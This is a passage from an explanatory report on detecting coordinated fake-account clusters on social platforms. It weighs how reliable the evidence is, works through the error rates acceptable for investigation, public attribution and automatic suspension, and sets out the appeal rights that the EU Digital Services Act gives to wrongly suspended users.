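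Platforms also hold other evidence, such as which accounts log in from the same phone, use the same recovery address or pay for advertising with the same card. As an invented example, suppose half of the campaign accounts shared a device with another account in their cluster, but only one in 1,000 of the wrongly flagged accounts did. Keeping only accounts that shared a device would then raise precision from 7% to about 98%. The real rates depend on the kind of evidence. A shared internet address is weak evidence, because a mobile network can put thousands of customers behind one address. A shared phone is stronger evidence, but families share phones, and an agency may run the accounts of a dozen legitimate clients from one office. Operators can also avoid most of these traces by using proxies and separate devices.

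AI companies also hold evidence. OpenAI could link accounts that posted against American data centres because their operators had used ChatGPT to write the posts. Operators who run an open model on their own computers leave no such record with the company that made the model.

Outside researchers can see almost none of this, and Silva and colleagues write that the lack of transparency from most platforms hampers progress. Researchers can still check a cluster against public evidence that wasn't used to build the graph, such as profile pictures, creation dates or the operator's own mistakes. For example, the usernames of the 68 TikTok accounts all began with the same candidate's name. Such evidence can show that accounts belong together, but will rarely show who runs them.

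### Three uses of a cluster

The tolerable error rate depends on what happens to the people in the cluster. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, point out that the two kinds of error have unequal consequences, because missed campaigns let harm grow while false positives erode users' trust. The figures below are rough judgements, not established standards.

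| Use | Who bears the cost of an error | Error it can bear |
|---|---|---|
| Lead for an investigator | Mainly the investigator, in wasted time | Nine clusters in ten may be innocent |
| Public attribution | The people accused, and the public | Almost none, since investigators can check each claim by hand |
| Automatic suspension | The account's owner, who gets no hearing first | Perhaps one wrong suspension in 100 |

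An investigator who treats 20 clusters as leads and finds two campaigns has used the time well, as long as the list of suspects stays private. Vargas and colleagues intended their classifier for this purpose, to help analysts accumulate evidence day by day. At platform scale, however, checking each of the 1,079,000 flagged accounts for five minutes would take about 90,000 hours, or roughly 50 people working for a year. This is a good reason to check clusters before individual accounts.

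Public attributions combine several claims, such as that the accounts are fake and that a certain state runs them. If an attribution makes five claims, each 95% certain and independent of the others, it is only 77% certain as a whole. A graph provides the least support for the most specific claim, the operator's identity.

*Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) supported its claim of cooperation between states with detailed case studies of Cuba and Venezuela and of Russia and Iran. The claim stood for two years before Pantè and colleagues challenged it. The accounts already belonged to known campaigns, so no innocent user faced an accusation. The same mistake about a group of activists could damage their reputations and their cause, and a correction two years later would not undo the damage.

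The detector with 90% precision would suspend about 8,900 innocent people. If the platform ran it every month and it wrongly flagged different people each time, more than 100,000 would lose their accounts in a year. For only one suspension in 100 to be wrong, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0008%, over a thousand times lower than the original 1%. None of the graph methods discussed here has shown a rate near that on a whole platform. A platform can tolerate more errors if its response is milder, such as asking the owner to confirm a phone number or leaving suspicious accounts out of its recommendations while a person checks them.

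### What a wrongly suspended person can do

Meta and X let suspended users appeal online. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, sets minimum rights:

1. **An explanation.** Under Article 17, the platform must tell the user why it suspended the account. It must give the facts it relied on, the rule that the user allegedly broke, and whether it used automated means. The duty does not cover "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so a person whom the platform mistakes for a commercial spammer may get no explanation.
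2. **An internal complaint.** Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform may not leave it to software alone. Micro and small companies are generally exempt.
3. **An outside review.** Under Article 21, the user may take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. It should normally decide within 90 days. Its decision does not bind the platform, but the platform must pay the body's fees if the user wins.
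4. **A court.** None of these steps prevents the user from suing, and Article 54 allows claims for compensation.

These rights suit a dispute about a single post better than a dispute about a cluster. A user whose post is removed can explain what it meant. A fan whose account was removed because it behaved like 39 others can't see those accounts or the weights between them, and showing that she is a real person does not prove that she acted independently. A useful explanation would name the behaviour that linked her to the group, such as reposting the same 30 posts within a minute. Platforms have a reason to withhold such details, because operators could use them to avoid detection. The Act requires an explanation only as precise as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, which may allow a vague one.

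Appeals also help platforms find some of their errors. Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. If only a fifth of wrongly suspended people appeal, a platform that counts successful appeals will underestimate its errors at least fivefold. It would get a better estimate by having staff check a random sample of suspensions, including those nobody contested. Outsiders may be able to run such checks too, since Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society.
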